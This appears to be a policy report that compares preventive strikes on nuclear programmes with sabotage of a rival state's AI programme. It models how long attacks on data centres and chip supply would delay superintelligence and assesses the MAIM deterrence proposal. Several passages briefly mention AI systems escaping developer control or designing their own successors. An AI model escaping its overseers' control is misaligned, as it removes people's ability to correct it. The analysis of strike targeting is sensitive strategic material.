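In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi research reactor near Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said afterwards that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and brought another Holocaust on the Jewish people. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and it was under safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites. Iranian aircraft had bombed the reactor the year before but did little damage. Fuhrmann reports that the Israeli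 raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

Many people regard the Osiraq raid as the model of a successful preventive strike. The blog Duck of Minerva quotes a writer who thought it had halted Saddam's nuclear ambitions forever. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Reiter doubts even the more modest view that the raid may have kept Iraq from having a bomb before the 1991 Gulf War, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium.

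Evidence from Iraqi sources has since weakened the case for the raid. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, concludes that the attack triggered a secret nuclear weapons programme that had not existed before. The raid also forced Iraq onto a harder, slower technical route. The secret programme was grossly inefficient, but ten years later it had brought Iraq to the threshold of nuclear weapons capability.

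Defenders of the raid can still argue that the slower route gained enough time. Iraq did not have a bomb in 1991, and the war and the inspections that followed ended the programme. But Israel could not have known in 1981 that Saddam would invade Kuwait and provoke a war with an American-led coalition. The raid also made Iraq's work harder to find. American bombers left some nuclear facilities untouched in 1991, partly because Washington didn't know they existed or where they were.

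### Syria and Stuxnet

Israel's attack on Syria in September 2007 seems more clearly a success. It destroyed a reactor at al Kibar that Syria was building with North Korean help and had not yet switched on. The Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the air force could do this easily, but that attacking a sovereign country without warning would cause "severe blowback". After the Israeli raid, Syria bulldozed the remains and did not retaliate. Israel said nothing publicly about the raid for more than ten years, which made it easier for President Bashar al-Assad to deny that the reactor had existed and avoid having to retaliate.

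Fuhrmann points out that Iraq and Syria each had one main facility on which the rest of the programme depended, and that neither country was close to building a bomb. In each case, the attacker had to find and destroy only one building. Stopping a well-developed programme with several important sites, such as Iran's, is much harder.

The best-known cyberattack on a nuclear programme used Stuxnet, malicious software that security researchers discovered in 2010. It damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant by changing their speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has acknowledged it. It probably broke about 1,000 centrifuges, somewhat more than a tenth of those installed. Iran replaced them, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

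Iran did not go to war over Stuxnet, which supports Stokes's view that a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. But Stuxnet did modest damage and killed nobody. A cyberattack that set back a rival's most important programme by years would give the rival a much stronger reason to retaliate.

### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

By 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent used in weapons. The head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Iran denied wanting a bomb, and both the IAEA and the American government thought it had stopped developing warheads in 2003. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites between 13 and 24 June, and on 22 June the United States bombed the three most important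 ones, at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan.

President Trump declared the programme obliterated, and in July the Pentagon estimated the delay at up to two years. American intelligence estimates imply a delay of roughly six months. JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the agencies had put Iran three to six months from a bomb before the strikes and nine to twelve months afterwards. The latter estimate was unchanged in May 2026, after two months of a new war with Iran. LB.ua's *Reuters* (2026) attributes this partly to the later campaign's focus on conventional forces, leaders and the arms industry.

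These figures measure how long Iran would need once it decided to build a bomb, so the actual delay could be longer. Grossi said in October 2026 that nothing suggested Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the bombed sites, the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Fear of another attack may be holding Iran back. Iran could also be working at a site that nobody outside the country knows about.

The strikes left the rest of the world knowing much less about Iran's programme. IAEA inspectors used to visit Iranian facilities almost every day, but Iran has kept them out of the bombed sites, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). In November 2026 they still could not verify the location or condition of the 440 kilograms. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that Iran told the agency about a new enrichment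 plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing began. No inspector has ever seen the plant, and its precise location is unconfirmed.

In both Iraq and Iran, the attacker gained time but lost sight of part of the programme. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that strikes can drive a weapons programme underground while giving the attacker a false sense of security. A government considering a second strike would then have a less reliable list of targets than it had for the first.

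### What makes an attack more likely

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) compiled every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Using statistical models, they found that a state was more likely to attack or consider attacking if the two states had a history of violent conflict, if the state building the bomb had a highly autocratic government, or if their foreign policy interests diverged.

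Fox and colleagues (2020) re-ran the analysis with the original data and got the same result for violent conflict, an estimated coefficient of 2.84 with a standard error of 1.01. The margin of uncertainty is wide, from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the study gives better evidence that past conflict makes an attack more likely than it does of the size of the effect. Fox and colleagues repeated only the calculation and did not check whether Fuhrmann and Kreps had classified each case correctly, which matters when there are so few attacks to study.

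More surprisingly, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor of international condemnation deterred states from attacking. But nearly all the states that faced an attack in these cases had no nuclear weapons, so their attackers had much milder retaliation to fear than the United States or China would. It would be alarming if the finding also held for these two countries, because they fought each other in Korea and have very different interests, and China's government is autocratic.

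Some decisions seem to contradict the finding. In his later survey, Fuhrmann writes that the United States refrained from bombing China and North Korea partly because of the likely military consequences. India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute. India never attacked the plant, partly because it feared condemnation. Perhaps such consequences do little to stop governments from considering an attack but matter more when a leader has to decide whether to order one.

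### The law on striking first

The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against each other, with an exception in Article 51 for self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers read this to mean that the attack must already have begun. Others think states still have an older customary right to strike first if an attack is imminent. They usually take their standard from the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, argued that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The force also had to be proportionate to that need.

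Israel claimed self-defence after bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor, but the reactor was not yet running and any bomb was probably years away. In June 1981 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, with the United States voting in favour. The Council condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter and affirmed that Iraq had a right to a peaceful nuclear programme and was entitled to redress. It called on Israel to place its nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards but imposed no sanctions.

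States have not applied this standard consistently since then. Few leaders condemned the attack on Syria, and some observers concluded that many governments were privately pleased. In June 2025 the United States told the Security Council that it had bombed Iran in collective self-defence with Israel. But according to the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, Grossi told the agency's board that any armed attack on nuclear facilities used for peaceful purposes violates the principles of the Charter.

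A strike on an AI system still in training would be unlawful on either reading of Article 51. Training a model is not an armed attack, and a government that expects its rival to finish in six months has time to deliberate and to try negotiation or other alternatives. The legal case for striking would be stronger if the rival had finished the system and was about to use it for an attack as destructive as an armed one. A state whose data centres had been bombed could invoke Article 51 itself and lawfully respond with necessary and proportionate force. The Security Council would probably be unable to condemn either side, because China and the United States can both veto its resolutions.

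Sabotage by software is harder to classify. Lawyers disagree about whether Stuxnet was serious enough to count as an armed attack, even though it broke machinery. An operation that only corrupted a training run would be less likely to qualify, so the victim might have a legitimate grievance but no right to respond with military force.

The laws of war limit what an attacker may hit, even in a lawful war. An attacker may not strike a civilian object unless it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A data centre that runs an army's planning software could meet this test, but it is unclear whether one training a model that might design weapons next year would. Many large data centres also serve businesses, hospitals and banks, so the attacker would have to weigh the expected harm to civilians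 against the military advantage. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions gives nuclear power stations special protection because of the danger of radiation, but data centres have no such protection.

Civilian status has done little to protect nuclear sites. Osirak was technically a civilian facility, and Iraq repeatedly bombed the Iranian power station at Bushehr while it was under construction. A government frightened enough to attack a data centre would probably call it military even if it also had other uses.

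### How far the comparison with AI holds

Nuclear and AI programmes both depend on large, expensive sites that satellites can photograph, but a photograph of a data centre does not show whether its computers are training a breakthrough model or streaming films. American analysts misread China's nuclear programme even though they knew where its main plants were and understood the two ways of making a bomb. AI has no equivalent of the IAEA's inspectors, so a government worried about a rival's laboratories would at first know about as little as the rest of the world now knows about Iran's uranium.

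AI also develops much faster than nuclear weapons did. China needed almost ten years from Mao's decision to build a bomb to the first test, and the American debate about it lasted more than three. Robert Johnson therefore had time to draft and revise his studies, discuss them with other departments and change some minds. A president with six months' warning of a Chinese AI breakthrough might have to decide whether to attack before anyone had written such a study.

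The same speed could make a short delay more valuable. A six-month delay is a disappointing result for the bombing of Iran, but six months is about the gap between the best American and Chinese models. An attacker that expected to reach superintelligence within that time might consider a strike successful even if the rival later recovered completely.

A superintelligent AI might also give its owner a different kind of power than a bomb does. The Soviet and Chinese bombs made it dangerous to attack those countries, but did not let either country dictate terms to the United States. Robert Johnson's reasons for leaving China alone apply to AI only if Fearon is right that AGI would not shift power very much between nuclear states.

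The largest difference between these cases and a strike on a rival's AI programme is that China and the United States already have nuclear weapons, while the countries whose nuclear programmes Israel and the United States bombed had none. The closest to an exception came in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor, but Iraq was already at war and the missiles landed far from it. There are too few cases to prove that nuclear weapons protected the Soviet Union and China, which also had enormous armies. The United States also spared China in 1964, before China had a bomb. But Robert Johnson was worried that China would retaliate by attacking Taiwan or American bases in Asia, whereas China can now reach American cities with nuclear missiles.

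## What an attack would destroy and how long the delay would last

An AI programme needs data centres, electricity to run them and factories to make their chips. It also needs trained models and researchers who can build better ones. An attacker can destroy buildings and machines, but the rival can keep copies of its model files in many places, and its researchers can work elsewhere. Unless the rival gives up, the attack delays it only until it replaces the hardware.

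### Data centres, electricity and chip factories

Developers now build the largest AI data centres from empty land in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a wider range, from just over one year to about 3.6 years. Rebuilding could be faster if the attack left the building usable. Epoch AI allows 150 days between the completion of a data centre's roof and its first operation to fit out the interior, install the racks of chips and connect the network. A victim with spare chips and power might therefore reopen a gutted building in about five months, though this is a peacetime figure.

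Electricity could take longer. Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center* reports that a new grid connection now takes four years or more, compared with 12 to 18 months in 2022. Most manufacturers take two to four years to deliver a large transformer. But part of the wait for a connection is for studies and approvals, which a government could shorten in an emergency. Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists permitting rules and political opposition among the constraints on American building, and an attack on American soil would probably remove much of both.

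A government could also divert power from other users. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that American AI data centres will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5 per cent of average American generation and 2.5 per cent of China's.

Chip factories are the hardest part of an AI programme to replace. Perhaps ten plants in the world make the most advanced AI chips or package them with their memory. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the chips American developers use, began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. It had experienced engineers and working suppliers, which a country rebuilding after an attack might not have. But chips already in data centres would keep working after the factory that made them was destroyed. Much of the American supply also comes from Taiwan,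 so China could not cut it off by force without starting a much larger conflict.

### Files, methods and people

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Developers save copies of a model repeatedly during training. If they keep a recent copy at another site, an attack on the data centre destroys the machines and the work done since that copy, but the developers do not have to start again.

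Keeping more copies also gives thieves more chances to steal the model. Wildeford writes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. A developer worried about theft might keep only one or two closely guarded copies, which an attacker would have a better chance of destroying.

Researchers record their training methods in code, notes and published papers, and remember a good deal more, so an attack cannot undo discoveries the rival has already made. It can delay new ones by leaving researchers with fewer chips to run the experiments that test their ideas.

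A fairly small number of people matter most to an AI programme. Hoover Institution (2026) puts the number of elite engineers and data scientists in the hundreds, and also counts electricians and other skilled builders among the limits on AI development. Losing many of these people at once would hurt a programme badly. But researchers work for several competing companies and use data centres remotely, often from another part of the country. A laboratory that lost its director would still have deputies and staff who knew how its training runs worked, and the government could bring in more from other laboratories. A secret project whose knowledge was confined to one small team in one place would be much more exposed.

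### Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf

The best evidence of how an attack affects a large data centre comes from the Gulf. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military.

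The strikes knocked out two of the three "availability zones" in AWS's Emirati region. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reported that the outages affected banking and payments. Availability zones are physically separate groups of data centres, designed so that a fire or power failure in one does not stop the others. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* explains that the zones in a region typically lie within about 100 kilometres of each other, so they offer little protection against a military attack on the whole area.

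The drones seem to have destroyed few computers directly. Centrum.cz describes an internal AWS document, obtained by Business Insider, about a Dubai building that was hit directly. The document listed 14 racks of servers as out of action and five more as affected, which is very few for a large data centre. But the building had significant structural damage, its cooling had failed, and water from the fire-suppression system had leaked inside.

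Repairs have taken much longer than the initial damage might suggest. At the end of April AWS still listed 37 services in the Emirates as disrupted and expected recovery to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). In September AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the three Emirati zones. Damage to several zones had effectively taken the whole Bahrain region offline, according to Haranas' *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026). AWS was still replacing equipment in the Emirates, and for Bahrain it promised only another update in early 2027.

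Most customers were back in business long before then, because they had backups or could copy their data to AWS sites in other countries. Careem, which runs a popular app in the Middle East, moved its systems overnight and announced the next day that its services were fully restored. Customers whose only copy was in a damaged building lost it permanently. An AI developer that kept copies of its model weights in several countries could recover its files as Careem did, but it would still need to find somewhere else to train.

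The Gulf outage is not a reliable forecast of how long an attack would delay a frontier AI programme, meaning one that builds the most advanced models. The sites ran general cloud services, and there is no sign that anyone was training a leading model in them. Amazon could serve most of its customers from elsewhere, so it had little reason to rush expensive equipment into a war zone. More attacks hit Bahrain during repairs, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz made heavy electrical and cooling equipment slower and more expensive to bring in. A government that thought its survival depended on AI would try much harder to restore its machines, although it could face the same difficulties if the war went on.

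Work on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf has also generally continued despite the attacks and much higher insurance costs, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). The Emirates is considering spreading its planned five-gigawatt AI campus across the country. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports that officials have also hinted at underground data centres, but that OpenAI has yet to sign a lease for the fifth of the campus it was expected to take. Dispersed and buried sites are more expensive, but Burdette and Demelash recommend them to make a preventive attack less attractive.

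### Why losing most of its chips might cost a country little time

New chips are arriving so quickly that a country could lose most of its compute and soon have more than before. In late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 13 of the largest American data centres together held compute equal to about 2.5 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that one supplier, Broadcom, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, and that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

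Suppose a country has 100 units of compute today and its stock grows at the same rate, so that it expects to have 250 units in a year and 625 in two years. An attack destroys 90 of the 100 units, but new chips keep arriving as planned and the country has somewhere to put them. After t years it has

100 × 2.5^t − 90

units. It is back to 100 units in a little over eight months. It reaches 250 units four months late, and 625 less than two months late. The attacker has destroyed nine-tenths of what the rival has now, but only about a seventh of what it would have had in two years.

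The loss to research is somewhat larger, because researchers need compute all year. The country would take about 17 months to do the computing it would otherwise have done in the first 12.

Suppose an attack instead hits chip factories, leaving the data centres untouched but cutting chip deliveries to a tenth of what the country had planned. The table shows how many months late the country would reach each level of compute.

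| What the attack destroys | 100 units (already installed) | 250 units (planned for one year ahead) | 625 units (planned for two years ahead) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent of current compute | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 90 per cent of future deliveries | 0 | 24 | 28 |
| Both | 30 | 30 | 30 |

If the rival already has all the chips it needs, destroying the factories would not delay it. If it needs several times as many as it has, the factories matter much more than the data centres. The delays would be shorter in practice than in the table, which does not account for repairs to the factories, other suppliers, or software improvements that let a developer do more with the chips it has.

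### A model of strikes on compute

A quantitative model published in 2026 includes these improvements, along with data on real chips and data centres. It estimates how long attacks on compute would delay the United States or China in reaching superintelligence.

The model starts with the amount of "effective compute" a developer would need to train a particular system, such as a superhuman AI researcher or a superintelligence. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A country that lost half its chips would have as much effective compute as before if its researchers then found a method that needed half as many calculations for the same result.

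The model next forecasts how much physical compute each country will have. It takes the worldwide total from an existing forecast and uses Epoch AI's data to estimate national shares and how each country's compute is spread across sites. Data on China are sparse, so its share of about 14 per cent comes from separate estimates of chip supply and demand. The model lowers this to 9 per cent by the time of the attack, assuming that Washington will have partly closed off China's imports, smuggling and remote rental of chips. Epoch AI estimates that about 10 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China and 72 per cent in the United States.

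A third component, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, links compute to software progress. Researchers need chips to test new algorithms and, increasingly, to run AI systems that help design the tests, so losing chips slows software progress too. The slowdown is less than proportional to the loss of chips, because each extra chip adds less to research than the one before.

Finally, the model represents several kinds of attack by removing compute from the forecast, then calculates how much later the country reaches its target.

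Attacks on only the largest data centres destroy between 50 and 90 per cent of a country's current compute. But they delay superintelligence very little because, as the simple example suggests, new chips soon outnumber those lost.

Attacks on the chip supply chain alone cause a delay almost ten times as long at its peak. They work best several years before the target and do little once the rival has installed most of the chips it needs.

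Destroying a country's existing chips and also cutting its future deliveries does not raise the peak delay much, but it keeps the attack effective for longer. With most of its existing chips gone, the country depends more on future deliveries, so cutting them hurts it more.

In the most extreme scenario, the attacker destroys 90 per cent of existing compute and then 90 per cent of whatever the rival adds each month. This causes the longest delays, because the damaged factories make few chips and most of those are destroyed before they have been used much. But the attacker would have to keep bombing a nuclear-armed country for as long as it wanted the delay to last.

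The model's results suggest that extensive attacks would cause a delay of roughly one to five years. An attack in the last year before superintelligence did not cause a delay of more than three years in any scenario. The attacker would have to hit several dozen sites, and might need more than one successful strike on each.

Even that number of sites may be too low. The 86 sites worldwide that Epoch AI tracks hold about 44 per cent of global AI compute, so destroying 90 per cent of American compute today could require attacking far more than a few dozen sites. In the model, future compute is concentrated in a small number of very large sites. This has some support, since the size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months, while new capacity worldwide has doubled every nine.

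The model's author considers a Chinese attack on the American programme almost infeasible. China would have more sites to destroy, much farther from its own bases, and it relies so heavily on imported chips that attacking the American supply chain would also damage its own. An American attack on China would still be enormously difficult. Because China is currently behind, it has more reason to worry about losing the race, but it is also less able to stop the race by force.

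### What the victim could do with its surviving chips

Even these delays depend on the victim continuing to use its compute as before. In peacetime, a country's AI chips belong to many companies, which use a lot of them to serve customers. After an attack, the government could take over the surviving chips and give them to its leading laboratory. In the model, that laboratory receives 90 per cent of surviving and future compute and uses all of it for research. This nearly cancels the delay from a combined attack on data centres and the supply chain.

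Suppose the leading laboratory has 20 of the country's 100 units and uses 37 per cent of them to serve customers, the share assumed in the model. That leaves 12.6 units for research. An attack then destroys 90 of the country's units, and the government gives the laboratory nine of the remaining ten, all for research. The country has lost nine-tenths of its chips, but the laboratory's research compute has fallen by less than a third. If deliveries continue, the laboratory has 144 units for research a year later, compared with about 32 if there had been no attack, so the attacker would have done better not to strike the data centres.

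Pooling the surviving chips would be easier because ownership is already concentrated. Five American companies held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But businesses that depend on AI would lose access to it, and the chips would be of different types and in different places, which makes them harder to use for a single training run.

A government can also pool its compute only once. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* expects China to centralise its compute even without an attack, so that at least one Chinese laboratory can come close to matching the Americans. If China had already done this before an attack, it would have much less compute left to pool afterwards. The same would be true of the American government if it had already taken over its AI industry because it thought superintelligence was near. The model may therefore overstate how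 much pooling would help in the situation where an attack is most likely.

### Attacking early or late

An early attack on the supply chain would cause the longest delay, but the attacker would have the least evidence that it was necessary. Several years before superintelligence, the rival's models might be writing software and answering customers' questions, with no sign that they would lead to a decisive advantage. A president would have to start a war with a nuclear power and wreck a large part of the world's chip industry on the basis of a forecast. Many forecasts of AI progress have been wrong by years in both directions.

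If she waited for clearer evidence, such as an AI system that could plainly do the work of leading scientists, the rival would probably have installed most of the chips it needed. Destroying the factories would then achieve little, so she would have to attack many data centres on the rival's territory. That is more likely to provoke retaliation, and would delay the rival by three years at most.

The advantage of attacking early does not apply to data centres. In the simple example, destroying 90 per cent of current compute delays the rival by eight months if it needs 100 units and by less than two months if it needs 625. An attack that misses the factories therefore causes a longer delay if it comes just before the rival would have succeeded, so the attacker needs very good intelligence about when that will be.

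### What could make the delay longer or shorter

The model assumes that the victim keeps building as fast as it had planned. If the victim slowed down, the delay could be much longer than the model's estimate. Private investors might not want to pay for billion-dollar buildings that a foreign air force has started bombing, and insurers might refuse to cover them. But the government could pay instead. The Carnegie Endowment puts this year's spending on compute by the biggest American technology companies at about $670 billion, or 2 per cent of GDP, and countries have spent a far larger share of their income on major wars.

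Slower growth in chip production would also lengthen the delay. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is slowing, though they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between two generations of chips. If compute grew 1.5-fold each year instead of 2.5-fold, the country in the example would need about 19 months to get back to 100 units instead of eight. A shortage of electrical transformers or grid connections could have a similar effect, because new chips are useless until they have power.

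Progress in software could shorten the delay. In the model, AI speeds up AI research so much that algorithms improve very quickly near the end, so even large attacks don't cause a long delay at that stage. If research turns out to need more experiments on more chips, an attack would hold the rival back for longer. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better algorithms, better hardware and methods for spreading training across many sites will eventually make big data centres unnecessary for advancing AI. Destroying a small set of buildings would then no longer be worthwhile.

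The attacker also has to know where the important compute is. *Against racing to AGI* gives the example of a government that fires missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believes its opponent is training its most advanced system there. The opponent might have started hiding its work for fear of such an attack. American intelligence made a similar mistake about China's nuclear programme in the 1960s.

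The victim might be able to recover through theft before replacing its hardware. If Wildeford is right that China could steal an American model, a Chinese laboratory that had lost its data centres could try to steal the weights of the system that had overtaken it. The laboratory would need far fewer chips to run that system than to train its own, although using it for large-scale research would take many more.

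Whether the delay would be useful depends on what happens to the attacker's own programme. The gap between American and Chinese models is less than a year, so a one-year delay to the leader would let the other country overtake it if its own data centres survived. The victim could respond by bombing the attacker's data centres, which would be a more proportionate reply than a nuclear strike and might leave both countries about as far apart as before.

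An attacker might want to use the delay for purposes other than winning, such as negotiating limits on AI or making it safer. The model's author thinks an attack would make both harder. The victim would probably move its programme into hardened sites under military control, much as Iraq turned to secret work after the Osirak raid. It would probably also concentrate on AI that could protect it from another attack.

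## Threatening sabotage to deter a race to superintelligence

An attack on a rival's AI programme would gain the attacker a few years at most and could start a nuclear war. A threat to attack might achieve more, because a government that expected its rivals to sabotage any attempt to build superintelligence might never try, and no attack would be needed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) builds a strategy on this idea and calls it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data.

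### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that powerful states will sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance, even without a formal doctrine. They call this the default regime and say it describes how the world already works. States would do this because a rival that controlled a superintelligence could threaten their survival, and a superintelligence that escaped its developers' control could threaten everyone's. AI projects are also easy to disrupt, because they need enormous data centres and scarce chips, and most laboratories have weak security.

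They also claim states should try to make this regime stable. Without a shared understanding, a frightened government might attack too early, or its rival might mistake a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. They want governments to make clear what would provoke sabotage and how far it would go, and to leave their own AI projects exposed to it. MAIM is part of a wider strategy that also includes keeping advanced chips away from terrorists and making sure the United States doesn't fall behind.

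The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder, a series of steps from mild to severe. A state would begin with espionage. It could then move to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argues that going step by step gives the rival several chances to back down and lets the attacker find out whether milder measures work before trying harsher ones.

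Several of the proposed measures would make an attack less harmful or less necessary. Governments would put large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would avoid hardening these sites, since a rival might see a data centre in a bunker as preparation for a bid for dominance. They would also let each other inspect their AI projects, perhaps with AI systems doing part of the inspection.

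Hendrycks and colleagues propose an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors without human researchers, as an example of what should provoke sabotage. Laboratories already use AI to help with research, but people still direct the work. A recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, and it is also when developers seem most likely to lose control.

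In 2023, before MAIM was proposed, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, called in *TIME* for an international ban on frontier AI development and wrote that participating states should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. Those states would be enforcing a rule they had agreed on, whereas MAIM could begin without any treaty, so each state would judge for itself whether its rival had gone too far.

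### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM is a play on mutual assured destruction, or MAD, the condition in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Under both, each side is cautious because it remains vulnerable. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences, which is similar to asking countries not to put their data centres in bunkers.

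But a nuclear power that relies on MAD fires only after its enemy has fired, whereas under MAIM a state attacks because of what its rival is building. Michael Mazarr, a RAND analyst, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that peace during the Cold War depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first, and that MAIM inverts this logic by making striking first official policy.

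In their reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this difference. They compare MAIM to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme and call it pre-emption, though sabotaging an unfinished AI system would be preventive. Iran is a slightly awkward model for a policy that depends on transparency, because inspectors lost most of their view of the programme when it was bombed.

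In their article, Wildeford and Delaney list the features that make MAD work. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, and the victim can detect it before impact and identify the attacker. Enough of the victim's weapons would survive and reach their targets to make the attack a disaster for the attacker. The weapons don't launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI lacks most of these features. AI progress is gradual and partly hidden, sabotage may fail, and an AI system might escape control.

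Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, so critics are judging it by the wrong standards. They also point out that MAD has lasted even though its assumptions never fully held. The first reply answers some of the criticisms, since a saboteur doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike. But clear warning matters more under MAIM than under MAD, because a government that wrongly believes a rival is close to superintelligence would attack a country that had done nothing to it. One defender of MAIM conceded in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article that poor visibility and doubts about whether sabotage would work make MAIM less stable than MAD.

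### Delaney's estimate

Oscar Delaney of IAPS later put numbers on the argument. He imagines the United States in the lead and China threatening sabotage, and reduces MAIM to three premises:

1. China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. By this he means that the Communist Party would lose power or that China would cease to be a great power.
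2. If so, China will act to prevent it, and its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months.
3. If both are true, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

Delaney gives the first premise a probability of about 70 per cent, and the second and third about 60 per cent each. Multiplying these gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25 per cent. He says he is treating the premises as largely independent, but the multiplication does not require independence, because he estimated the second premise assuming the first is true, and the third assuming the first two are.

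The same figures also give the probability of each way the argument could fail.

| What happens | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect disempowerment | 0.3 | 30% |
| China expects it, but does not delay American AI by six months | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China delays American AI, but the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
| China delays American AI, and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

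The most worrying figure is the 17 per cent, which covers cases in which China has done serious damage to American AI and the United States carries on anyway, so both governments have to decide whether to escalate. By these numbers, a damaging Chinese campaign would have a two-in-five chance of failing to make the United States back down.

The total is quite sensitive to the estimates. It would be 39 per cent if each were ten percentage points higher and 15 per cent if each were ten points lower. Delaney's wording may also make the total too low. His conclusion covers threats as well as attacks, but his second premise counts only attacks that cause a real delay. It should also count cases in which the threat alone makes the United States hold back, so that China never has to attack.

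### Whether China would expect to lose everything

Chinese leaders do not seem to believe the first premise at present. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model, and do not see a moment of great strategic danger approaching. Delaney's 70 per cent is therefore a forecast that Chinese opinion will change. He expects this to happen as AI grows more powerful and China's spies follow American progress closely. He also notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's type of AI model can lead to superintelligence, so China could be taken by surprise if they are wrong.

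The premise also depends on how fast AI improves. If progress is very fast, China may not notice in time, and if it is slow, the United States may never gain a decisive lead. Delaney thinks a transition lasting months to years would give China both a reason and the time to act. Even then, China's nuclear weapons might keep it from being dominated, as Fearon argues. But China might also fear an American superintelligence that nobody controlled, which would be a threat even if the United States did not want to dominate anyone.

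### Whether China would act

Delaney thinks China would take large risks to preserve its sovereignty, partly because no promise the United States made beforehand would bind it once it was dominant. He adds that even a dominant United States might decide against overthrowing China's government, because it could lose trade, divert resources from its own rapid growth, and still put its cities at risk if some Chinese nuclear weapons survived.

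China would also have less drastic options. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that it might let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, then steal the results and try to put them to better use. Sabotage would then damage the research China hoped to copy. Russia has less to lose from such damage because it cannot compete in AI, so Delaney thinks it may have more reason than China to attack.

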